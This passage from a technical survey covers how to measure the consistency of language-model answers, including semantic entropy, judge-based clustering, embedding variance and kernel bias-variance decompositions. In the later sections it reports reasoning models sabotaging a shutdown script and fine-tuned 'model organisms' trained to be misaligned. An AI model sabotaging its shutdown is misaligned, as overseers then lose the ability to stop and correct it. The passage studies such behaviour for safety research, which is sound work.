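5. **Entropy.** Compute $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ over the classes.

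In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three wordings and 0.33 over the two meanings.

A long answer has a lower probability than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so both teams often replace the probability of an answer with the geometric mean over its tokens. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this has little theoretical justification. The geometric mean also gives long answers more weight than their frequency warrants. A bias-variance decomposition needs the actual share of each answer, so counting how often each answer occurs is safer.

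The estimator in the 2023 paper averages −log $p_c$ over the classes with equal weight. For the Paris example, this would give 1.20 instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues weight each class by its probability, as the definition requires. Even with this weighting, a sample of ten answers can miss rare meanings. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes work showing that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low.

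### How well semantic entropy predicted errors

The original tests used the AUROC to measure how well high semantic entropy predicts a wrong answer. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Kuhn and colleagues tested open OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. On 8,000 TriviaQA questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for length-normalised entropy over wordings. On CoQA the figures were 0.77 and 0.75. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The number of meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.79.

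The gap was wider in the 2024 study, which tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Across the 30 combinations, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The models' use of full sentences may partly explain the wider gap, since full sentences can be reworded in more ways than the short answers in TriviaQA.

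Grouping by meaning has not always done better in later comparisons. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports six comparisons on each of several datasets. Semantic entropy did better than entropy over wordings in all six on NQ, a set of real Google queries. On another dataset it did worse in all six, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 against 0.85 to 0.88. *Anchor and Check* (2026) uses exact matching after a light clean-up of the text to group short answers to questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. This method needs no judge, but it counts paraphrases as different answers.

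Even a perfect judge would leave some errors undetected. A model that answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia has a semantic entropy of 0 and is always wrong. Farquhar and colleagues aim only at what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data. Like variance, semantic entropy measures spread without using the correct answer. (It also requires many answers per question, so some researchers train probes to estimate it from hidden states.)

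### The capital of Australia, by wording and by meaning

Once every answer belongs to a class, a free-text question becomes a multiple-choice question with the classes as options. Each answer becomes a one-hot vector, so all the decompositions for letter answers apply.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. It answers "Canberra" 4 times, "Sydney" 3 times and "Sydney, in New South Wales" 3 times. Canberra is correct, so the error rate is 0.6 however we group the wrong answers.

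| Measure | By wording | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer distribution | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Modal answer | Canberra | Sydney |
| Entropy | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Brier squared bias | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Brier variance | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Variance share (Brier) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Variance share (KL, as for letter answers) | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Zero-one bias | 0 | 1 |
| Zero-one variance | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If each exact wording counts as a separate answer, a vote returns the correct answer, Canberra, and the model seems to vary around it with two different errors. Grouping answers by meaning combines those errors into one wrong answer, Sydney, which the model usually gives and which therefore wins the vote. Under the Brier score, this grouping moves 0.18 from variance to squared bias and leaves the total at 1.20.

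Unlike printed options, classes come from the model's own answers, so their number changes from question to question. According to *SeSE* (2025), answers to TriviaQA questions usually form one or two classes, while about 30% of questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia passages, produce six or more. The correct answer also needs a class, even if the model never gives it, because bias is measured against it.

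All correct answers must fall into that one class. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. It is reasonable for a question about the capital of Australia, but not for a request to name any prime number, where 7 and 11 are both right and mean different things.

### What an equivalence relation requires

Sorting answers into separate classes is possible only if "has the same meaning as" is an equivalence relation. Such a relation has three properties:

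- Every answer is equivalent to itself (reflexivity).
- If A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A (symmetry).
- If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C (transitivity).

Two-way logical entailment has all three properties, but a judge's verdicts about entailment may not, because the judge makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each dataset and found their judge, a small language model called DeBERTa, was right on 92.7% of TriviaQA samples and about 95% of CoQA samples. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so if mistakes were independent, 92.7% accuracy would mean about three wrong verdicts per question. At a high sampling temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsense and the judge's accuracy fell to 61%.

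Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's verdicts are not strictly transitive and that the classes can therefore depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a model dates an event to "1998", "October 1998" and "1 October 1998", and the judge treats two dates as equivalent if they differ by one level of detail but not two. If "October 1998" comes first, both other answers match it and all three form one class, with an entropy of 0. If "1998" comes first and "October 1998" second, those two form a class. Greedy clustering then compares "1 October 1998" only with "1998", so it goes into a separate class and the entropy is 0.64.

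Kuhn and colleagues did not find this to be a noticeable problem in practice. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) also use greedy clustering to group generated code, and note that it needs fewer comparisons than checking every pair.

Comparing every pair of answers removes the dependence on order. *VISTA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, puts two answers in the same class if a chain of equivalent pairs connects them. The three dates then always form one class. However, a single pair mistakenly judged equivalent can merge two large classes that no other equivalent pair connects.

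### Partial and more specific answers

Some difficulties would remain even with a perfect judge of entailment. "Sydney, in New South Wales" implies "Sydney", but on a strict reading "Sydney" does not imply the state. Two-way entailment would then put the two answers in separate groups, although both are wrong in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two sampled answers gave the date 1 October 1998, and a third gave only the year 1998. The procedure put the third answer in a separate class and wrongly flagged the model's answer as a confabulation.

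For a separate test on biographies written by GPT-4, the same team used a looser rule. Two answers matched if at least one implied the other and the judge detected no contradiction in either direction. Under this rule, "1998" would match both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", although the two full dates contradict each other. The looser rule is therefore not transitive, even with a perfect judge, and does not give well-defined classes. The strict rule does, but it separates answers that differ only in their level of detail.

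The right level of detail depends on the purpose of the question. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical answers, accepts that several groupings may be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. Choosing one is hard, and the study's instructions to the judge conflict in some cases. The judge is told to group answers that recommend the same drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs, but amoxicillin and ampicillin are different drugs in the same class.

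### Spectral clustering of noisy verdicts

*A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) treats the judge's verdicts as noisy data. Each answer is a point in a graph, and a line connects two answers if the judge labels them equivalent. The judge does this with probability *p* if the answers have the same meaning and with probability *q* if their meanings differ.

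Liu then recovers the classes with spectral clustering. The method uses a table *E* of verdicts, with 1 for a line and 0 for none, and a diagonal table *D* of how many lines each answer has. It computes *K* eigenvectors of *D* − *E*, where *K* is the number of classes. These give each answer *K* coordinates, which are similar for answers with similar patterns of lines. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the answers into *K* groups. Every verdict contributes to the result, so one mistake matters less than in greedy clustering.

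Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the entropy of the classes the method recovers converges to the entropy of the true classes as the number of answers, *n*, grows. For a fixed number of classes of similar size, the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. The error in how the sampled answers represent the model's true distribution shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, because there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 verdicts to average over but only *n* answers.

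To test the method, Liu generated 30, 50 or 70 sentences that listed a man's hobbies in different orders. Two sentences had the same meaning if they listed the same hobbies. Six language models served as judges:

| Judge | *p* | *q* | *p* − *q* | Average error in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
| Ministral | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Cohere Command R | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
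| Phi-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

Phi-3.5 missed a third of the equivalent pairs, but the entropy was still nearly right. The method usually failed when *p* − *q* was below about 0.4, a threshold the theory does not predict. Llama failed because it recognised few equivalent pairs, and Ministral failed because it accepted most of the non-equivalent pairs.

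The consistency result depends on mistakes being random, but real judges also make systematic ones. If a judge decides that "Sydney" and "Sydney, in New South Wales" don't match because of the extra detail, it will probably reject all nine such pairs in the Canberra example. The graph then has three separate parts, and more answers would only make the wrong grouping look more certain. The method also needs *K* in advance or an estimate of it, and in this example the dispute is whether there are two classes or three. Liu suggests estimating *K* by cross-validation, and acknowledges that the measure does not handle texts that partly agree.

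Liu prefers entropy to variance because texts have no obvious mean, but the one-hot vectors of their classes do.

### Judging whether two answers state the same fact

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, attribute most of the weakness of these measures to the judge that decides whether two answers match, rather than to the formula applied afterward. In their view, two answers should match if they give the same factual answer to the question, whatever else they contain.

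They first tested existing judges on pairs of answers whose relation was known. For 1,000 questions, they paired the shortest correct answer with the longest. An entailment model gave these equivalent pairs an average score of only 0.29 out of 1. Another common approach turns each answer into a vector with a general-purpose sentence encoder and measures how closely the vectors align. Even when they changed only the key fact in an answer, so that the two versions contradicted each other, this approach gave an average similarity of 0.91.

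Their replacement is an encoder that reads the question together with each answer. To train it, they sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. Each training example has two correct answers and one wrong answer to the same question. Training pulls the vectors of the correct answers together and pushes the vector of the wrong answer away. Since all three answers share a topic, the encoder has to pick out the fact that distinguishes the wrong answer from the correct ones. After training, two answers count as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.5.

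The team then kept the semantic entropy formula and changed only the judge. The table gives the AUROC on six datasets, each averaged over three models. None of these datasets or models were used in the training.

| Dataset | Type of question | Entailment | Factual equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions | General facts | 0.488 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA | Facts that need several steps | 0.674 | 0.725 |
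| OKVQA | Images and outside knowledge | 0.643 | 0.733 |
| VizWiz | Photos taken by blind people | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| ADVQA | Deliberately hard image questions | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| Average | | 0.610 | 0.726 |

The new judge improved 120 of 126 results across seven measures of uncertainty, some of which use graded similarities instead of classes. It was also about 30 times as fast, because it processes each answer once instead of once per pair.

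The entailment scores in this comparison are unusually low. The TriviaQA score is 0.577, far below the 0.83 that Kuhn and colleagues reported in 2023. Hoche and colleagues did not limit answer length, which makes entailment harder to judge, and they used a DeBERTa model as the baseline judge. Farquhar and colleagues had chosen GPT-3.5 to judge sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters. The advantage may therefore be smaller when the baseline judge is a strong language model.

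A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee more accurate classes. With the counting version of semantic entropy, raising the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the AUROC from 0.724 to 0.751. But correct sentences and the bare names they contained had an average similarity of only 0.57, so a threshold of 0.7 would probably separate many of these pairs. Similarity above a threshold is also not transitive. For example, vectors at angles of 0°, 50° and 100° have similarities of 0.64 for neighbours and −0.17 for the outer pair.

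How wrong answers are grouped is especially important for a bias-variance decomposition. The encoder gave two sentences that both named Madrid as the capital of France a similarity of 0.98, so it can group identical mistakes. But its training examples never contain two different wrong answers, so it was not directly trained to distinguish, for example, Sydney from Melbourne as wrong answers for the capital of Australia.

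### Splitting one meaning and merging two

A judge can wrongly split one meaning into two classes or merge two meanings into one class. The effect on the Brier score depends on whether the correct answer is involved. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of answers in the two groups that the judge separates or combines. If one group belongs to the correct class with or without the error, *a* is its share.

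| Mistake | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits a wrong answer | +2*ab* | −2*ab* | No change |
| Merges two wrong answers | −2*ab* | +2*ab* | No change |
| Splits the correct answer, so that *b* counts as wrong | +2*ab* | +2*b*(1 − *a*) | +2*b* |
| Merges a wrong answer into the correct class, so that *b* counts as right | −2*ab* | −2*b*(1 − *a*) | −2*b* |

The 2*ab* term appears because the variance formula sums squared shares, and (*a* + *b*)² is larger than *a*² + *b*² by 2*ab*. In the Canberra example, 2*ab* is 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18.

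Splitting one wrong answer into several groups makes a repeated mistake look like different ones, which raises error-incoherence. Merging different wrong answers has the opposite effect. If the model had answered "Canberra" 4 times, "Sydney" 3 times and "Melbourne" 3 times, the variance share under correct grouping would be 0.55. A judge that merged the two wrong cities would lower it to 0.40 and change the zero-one bias from 0 to 1.

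Splitting the correct answer into two classes causes some correct answers to be counted as errors. All three of LLaMA 2's answers about BSkyB were acceptable, so the true error is 0. If the answer key has the full date and the judge puts the year alone in a separate class, the model appears to be wrong a third of the time, with a variance share of 0.67 and a zero-one bias of 0. If the key has only the year, the apparent error rate is two thirds, with a variance share of 0.33 and a zero-one bias of 1. Grading each answer separately would keep the error rate correct, but there would be two correct classes and so no single one to measure bias against.

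Merging answers that differ in meaning can eliminate the measured variance. Bouchard and colleagues applied entailment models to programs that language models had written for 1,711 coding problems. The entailment models failed to distinguish programs that behaved differently, and put most of them in a single class. A decomposition based on such classes would assign almost all errors to bias. The team instead prompted a language model to classify whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. When they checked by running the code, 93% to 97% of the pairs classified as equivalent were equivalent. Measures based on these classifications had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

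Such grouping mistakes can also produce false trends. Entailment models often put a short answer and a long one in different groups even when both state the same fact, so a model whose answers vary more in length will seem to have more variance. If answers to harder questions vary more in length, error-incoherence could rise with difficulty even though the facts in the answers are no less consistent. Repeating the decomposition with a strict and a loose grouping rule would give a range, such as 0.40 to 0.55 for the Canberra answers. A trend that appears under both rules is less likely to be caused by the judge's mistakes.

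## Open-ended questions with no answer key

Some questions, such as how a language model would feel about being shut down, have no correct answer. Bias, total error and error-incoherence cannot be computed for these questions because all three depend on a correct answer. The model's answers may still change from run to run, and this variance can be computed if there is a way to measure how far apart two written answers are.

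### The spread of thirty embedded answers

Hägele and colleagues faced this problem with the safety questions from Model-Written Evals, which cover topics such as self-preservation and a model's willingness to accept changes to its training objectives. In one version of the test, they removed the answer options. They asked each model every question 30 times and kept only the final answers, without the reasoning. They then used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for texts with similar content.

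Let $u_i$ be the embedding of answer *i* and $\bar u$ the mean of all *n* embeddings. The embedding variance is the mean squared distance to that centre:

$$V = \frac1n\sum_i \|u_i-\bar u\|^2.$$

This is the variance of a single number, computed for each position in the list and added up. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, which allows a simpler form. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is the sum of the products of their entries, and it is 1 if they are identical. If *H* is the average cosine over all pairs of different answers, then

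$$V = \frac{n-1}{n}(1-H).$$

Thirty answers with an average cosine of 0.8 have an embedding variance of 0.19.

Hägele and colleagues plotted this variance against the average length of the model's reasoning for each question. Answers generally varied more on questions with longer reasoning, for every model and all but a few question sets. The team describes the analysis as an initial exploration. On GPQA and SWE-bench, it also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. Here it compared only different questions, and a question that makes a model reason for longer may also invite a different kind of answer.

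The statistic does contain information about errors on questions with an answer key. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, computed it from ten answers to each question, using four open models and four sets of science and arithmetic questions. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.776, compared with 0.697 for semantic entropy, but on GPQA it was only 0.62 to 0.66. They also show that the embedding variance can't exceed 1 and reaches 1 whenever the vectors cancel out. Two tight groups of answers pointing in opposite directions therefore get the same value as answers scattered evenly in all directions.

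### Wording, length and detail in an embedding distance

The variance depends heavily on the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded Reddit comments with three encoders. Random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. A large set of unrelated comments would have an embedding variance of about 0.08, 0.48 or 0.89, so variances from different encoders are not comparable.

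With some encoders, longer texts also look more alike regardless of their content. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10 words or its first 150. With DeBERTa, the average cosine rose from 0.904 for the short versions to 0.968 for the long ones, so the variance fell from 0.096 to 0.032. With BGE the variance fell from 0.55 to 0.39, and with mpnet it hardly changed.

This effect could have biased the Hot Mess result in either direction. If models write longer final answers after longer reasoning, the added length would lower the measured variance, and the real increase would be larger than the measured one. If they write shorter final answers, the shorter length alone could produce an increase in measured variance.

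Differences in length and detail *among* the 30 answers have the opposite effect, because they move the answers apart. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) had a language model write two variants of each of about 83,000 short texts. One variant kept nearly every word but changed a fact, such as replacing magnesium with beryllium in a physics abstract. The other kept the facts but used a wordier style, and was about five times as long on average. With an ordinary encoder, the average cosine similarity to the original on the test texts was 0.992 for the altered copy and 0.827 for the faithful rewrite. The altered copy was closer to the original in 99.6% of cases.

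If half of a model's answers have one embedding and half have another, the variance is (1 − cosine)/2, where cosine is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. With Adeola's averages, a model that names magnesium on half its runs and beryllium on the other half, in otherwise identical words, has a variance of 0.004. A model that always names magnesium, but writes at length on half its runs, has a variance of 0.087. The change of style produces 21 times as much variance as the change of fact. Even after Adeola trained the encoder to rank the faithful rewrite first, it did so in only 29% of cases.

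Answers to safety questions can differ by a single decisive word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that compares embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. An instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness had a cosine similarity of 0.961 with an instruction to administer it. A model that gave each instruction half the time would have an embedding variance of 0.02. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes such high similarities to the way encoders learn about a word from the words around it. A verb and its opposite often appear with the same surrounding words.

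Frias shows that part of the problem is how people write, because reversing an instruction usually takes one word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best of nine encoder set-ups told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The test had only ten pairs per condition, but it suggests that some encoders do represent the decision in a sentence. This signal is easily lost in ordinary answers, where the wording varies freely. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) reports that writing style, as well as topic, affects how widely embeddings spread.

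The rise in embedding variance is therefore good evidence that answers differ more from each other on questions with longer reasoning, but weak evidence that the models change their position more often. A control from Liu and Shu could test whether answer length explains the rise. They repeated their analysis of Reddit comments with every comment replaced by a random one of similar length, and this reproduced 81% of an apparent difference in how the comments of two political groups had changed over time. For the safety questions, one could replace each answer with a similarly long answer to another question. If the variance still rose just as steeply with reasoning length, answer length would explain the trend.

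### Noise, bias and variance from samples alone

Embedding variance is a special case of the theory in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (Gruber and Buettner, 2024). The theory uses a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that measures the similarity of two outputs. The kernel must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, which guarantees that the squared distances built from it are never negative.

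Let ⟨*P*, *Q*⟩ be the average similarity between an output drawn from distribution *P* and an independent one drawn from *Q*, and write ‖*P*‖² for ⟨*P*, *P*⟩. If a model's answers follow the distribution *P* and the target is *y*, the kernel score is

$$S_k(P,y) = \|P\|^2 - 2\,E[k(\hat Y,y)],$$

where $\hat Y$ is an answer drawn from *P*. Lower scores are better. Answers that resemble the target lower the score, and answers that resemble each other raise it.

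The target can vary as well. If acceptable answers follow a distribution *Q*, averaging the score over them gives

$$\|P\|^2 - 2\langle P,Q\rangle = \|P-Q\|^2 - \|Q\|^2.$$

Now suppose that the predicted distribution itself changes, for example because someone retrains the model on new data. Call it $\hat P$, with mean $\bar P$. Splitting $\hat P - Q$ into $(\hat P-\bar P) + (\bar P - Q)$ and squaring, as in the derivation for a single number, makes the middle term average to zero. The result is

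$$E[S_k(\hat P,Y)] = \underbrace{-\|Q\|^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\|\bar P-Q\|^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{E\|\hat P-\bar P\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Every term consists of average similarities between outputs, so one can estimate them all from samples without access to the model's probabilities. The method therefore also works for closed commercial models. Gruber's doctoral thesis, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), proves that this decomposition is a special case of one based on Bregman divergences, the family that includes squared error and the KL divergence.

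The Brier score comes from the strictest possible kernel, which is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, ‖*P*‖² is the sum of the squared answer shares, and adding 1 to the kernel score gives the Brier score. The steady model from the first section chose the correct option A on 30% of runs and B on 70%, so ‖*P*‖² is 0.58, the kernel score is 0.58 − 2 × 0.30 = −0.02, and the Brier score is 0.98.

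Without a target distribution *Q*, the noise and the bias cannot be computed, because both depend on *Q*. For a question with many good answers, such as a request to name a prime number, one could collect reference answers and use their distribution as *Q*. This would avoid having to put 7 and 11 in one answer class, but it would be a demanding standard. If the references are half 7s and half 11s, a model that always answers 7 has a bias of 0.5 under the exact-match kernel, although it is never wrong. For a question about shutdown, choosing *Q* means deciding what the model ought to say.

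### Two levels of sampling

The variance in this theorem describes how much whole answer distributions differ. To estimate it, Gruber and Buettner obtain several models, for example by training on different data, and draw several outputs from each. The estimated variance is the average similarity of outputs from the same model minus the average similarity of outputs from different models. More outputs per model make the estimate less noisy, but it converges to the true value only as the number of models grows. Gruber and Buettner recommend at least ten models and at least as many outputs from each.

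Suppose every retrained version of a model answers A half the time and B half the time. Under the exact-match kernel, two answers match half the time whether they come from the same version or from different ones, so the variance is 0. If instead half of the versions always answer A and the other half always answer B, two answers from the same version always match, while two answers from independently drawn versions match half the time, so the variance is 0.5. In both cases, the pooled answers of all versions split evenly between A and B.

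If a study uses one fixed model, the model's answer distribution *P* is the same on every run, so the theorem's variance is zero. The spread of the model's answers is instead measured by the kernel entropy, −‖*P*‖², which one can estimate as minus the average similarity between pairs of answers.

The steady model's kernel entropy is −0.58. Adding 1 gives 0.42, the model's variance from the first section. Whether this spread is called entropy or variance depends on what counts as a prediction. The earlier sections treated each answer as a separate prediction, which puts all its weight on one option and changes from run to run. The theorem then gives a variance of 0.42, a bias of 0.98 and a total Brier error of 1.40. If the whole answer distribution is the prediction, the variance is 0 and the error is 0.98.

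The embedding variance in the Hot Mess study can also be written in terms of kernel entropy. With cosine similarity as the kernel, the estimated kernel entropy is −*H*, so the embedding variance equals (1 + kernel entropy) × (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Gruber interprets kernel entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness inherent in a task, and variance between models as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. This interpretation fits poorly when a single language model answers factual questions. The founding year of an organisation is not random, so if the model gives a different year on each run, the variation comes from a lack of knowledge.

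In tests of OPT models of several sizes on CoQA and TriviaQA, kernel entropy computed from embeddings predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy and the other methods in almost all cases. The best encoder for the task might differ for long answers. Two other experiments by Gruber and Buettner show that spread alone can mislead. In speech generation, the outputs with the largest errors had the least spread, because the model's predictions were too narrow. In image generation, the researchers made the digit 0 rare in the training data, and after a few rounds of training the models stopped producing it properly. The variance kept falling and only the bias rose, so nobody could have detected the failure from the decomposition without a target.

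### Ambiguity and indifference

Even answers that differ in meaning may not indicate that the model is incoherent. Graham and colleagues identify two reasons why a perfectly consistent agent might give conflicting answers.

An open-ended question can be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings. For example, Schlatter and colleagues told reasoning models to solve a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The models had probably interpreted the same unclear instruction differently in different runs.

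The other reason is indifference. When Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries, the models chose each country with a certain probability. A model with no preference still has to name a country, and weak associations with the names may decide which. Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, and GPT-4o took it in every comparison. The multiple-choice versions of the safety questions in the Hot Mess study may have a similar problem. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every run. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. The switching could reflect unstable values, or the model could have had no settled view and been forced to pick a letter.

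*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) tries to measure how much of the spread in answers comes from ambiguity in the question. It samples answers to several clarified versions of the question and computes an entropy from the table of kernel similarities between answers, once for all the answers together and once for each clarification. The pooled entropy is never lower than the average of the separate ones, and the difference is the spread that comes from switching between clarifications. According to the paper, this difference depends on how the clarifications are generated, so it does not measure the question's true ambiguity.

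### The 175-question study

Graham and colleagues instead tried to rule out both excuses by writing 175 short questions that a competent reader would understand in only one way. Each is either high-stakes or has a clearly desirable answer. In one, a user who has had four beers in two hours wants to hear that a ten-minute drive home is fine. Another asks whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail back the rest. Others ask the model what tools or goals it has, or what it would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control.

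The model can answer in any form and has room to reason. Its answer can be that the question is unclear or that it has no preference about the outcome. If it gives the same one of these answers on every run, or always refuses, the judge should count one position.

Two answers count as different only if they are incompatible, meaning that no single agent could sincerely stand behind both, for example because they make contradictory claims or recommend contradictory actions. The team sampled each model 20 times per question. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read all 20 answers side by side and sorted them into groups of mutually compatible answers. The team told the judge that finding no contradiction is common and perfectly acceptable. The score is the entropy of the group shares in nats (using natural logarithms). It ranges from 0, when all answers fall into one group, to log 20, or 3.00, when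 no two answers are compatible.

The 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06 nats. One differing answer among 20 gives an entropy of 0.20, so the average would be 0.06 if three questions in ten had one differing answer and the rest had none. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which the Hot Mess study had also tested.

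Graham and colleagues compared these models with versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow set of examples. Safety researchers study such fine-tunes as "model organisms", models made misaligned on purpose. One was trained on programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaw. Its average entropy was 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When the team asked it 20 times who it was, its answers described five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

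Lost ability might explain part of this result. The insecure-code model solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. But a version trained on examples with written-out reasoning solved 93%, and its entropy was only 0.27 nats lower, at about 0.62. For a different pair of fine-tunes, trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of harmless data brought consistency back to the original level. (A smaller experiment by the same team, with three framings of each question, showed a similar gap between chat models and fine-tunes.)

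### Checks on the judge

The results depend on the judge, so Graham and colleagues checked it in four ways. They ran it three times on all 5,075 sets of answers, shuffling the answers each time. The groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The entropy of a set typically varied by 0.04 nats between runs, which is small compared with the gap between 0.06 and 0.89.

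A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the main one almost as well, with an index of 0.85. The main judge made no mistakes on 87 artificial sets of answers with known groups. Some of these sets contained one opinion in several languages, and others contained a single dissenting answer among 20.

For the last check, the team clustered the answers' embeddings by cosine distance and compared the clusters with the judge's groups. When the judge split a set, the clustering also split it 95% of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the clustering found 6.3 clusters per set on average, while the judge found 1.5 groups. A method that splits nearly every set will agree with almost any split the judge makes. It would be more useful to know how often the clustering split sets that the judge left whole.

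None of these checks compares the judges with human readers, and both judges are Anthropic models that also graded other Anthropic models. The main evidence against favouritism is that the largest gap is between versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-4.1.

Graham and colleagues acknowledge several further limits. They judged for themselves which questions are clear and important, with no independent test of those judgements. Their idea of a clear-cut answer also resembles what companies train chat models to say, which may favour those models. A question that is hard or unimportant for a particular model could still count against it. Twenty answers can also miss rare behaviour, since a position that appears in 1% of a model's runs will be absent from 82% of such samples. They designed the method to flag only glaring contradictions, so a model with a low score may still be incoherent.

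### What counts as a difference

The counts of 6.3 clusters and 1.5 groups differ because they are based on different criteria for whether two answers are different. The table applies four such criteria to pairs of answers to the user who has had four beers. The entries for embeddings are predictions based on the experiments by Adeola and Frias.

| Pair of answers | Exact wording | Embedding distance | Two-way entailment | Incompatibility |
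|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short "no" and a long, detailed "no" | Different | Large | Usually different | Same position |
| "It is safe to drive" and "It is unsafe to drive" | Different | Small | Different | Different positions |
| "No", citing the law, and "no", citing slow reactions | Different | Moderate | Different | Same position |

Each column corresponds to a choice of kernel. The kernel for the judge's groups is 1 when two answers are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so Gruber and Buettner's theory also applies to these groups.

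The judge's criterion cannot be applied pair by pair, because compatibility is not transitive. Suppose that 8 of 20 answers accept being shut down, 8 resist it, and 4 only describe arguments on both sides. The 4 neutral answers are compatible with both the accepting and the resisting ones. If the judge groups them with either, the entropy is 0.67, and if it gives them their own group, the entropy is 1.05. A kernel that is 1 for every compatible pair would also produce a negative squared distance, −0.5, between an even mix of accepting and resisting answers and purely neutral ones. The judge has to decide where such answers belong when it forms the groups, and the criterion alone does not determine the choice.

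Like semantic entropy, entropy over positions does not depend on which position is the good one. If a model tells the drinker that driving is fine on 17 of 20 runs and advises against it on the other 3, the entropy is 0.42, the same as if the numbers were reversed. "Don't drive" is an easy choice of target for this question, though. With that as the correct class, variance makes up 15% of the Brier error for the model that usually approves of driving and 85% for the one that usually advises against it. Many of the 175 questions have a clearly desirable answer, so the same data could support a full decomposition for them.

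## How sampling temperature changes the measured spread

The 17-to-3 split in the drink-driving example would probably change if someone reset the sampling temperature, although the model itself would stay the same. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. At temperature *T*, the software divides each logit $z_k$ by *T* and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

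$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Since $e^{z_k/T}$ is $e^{z_k}$ raised to the power 1/*T*, the probabilities at any temperature follow from those at *T* = 1. If the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, then

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

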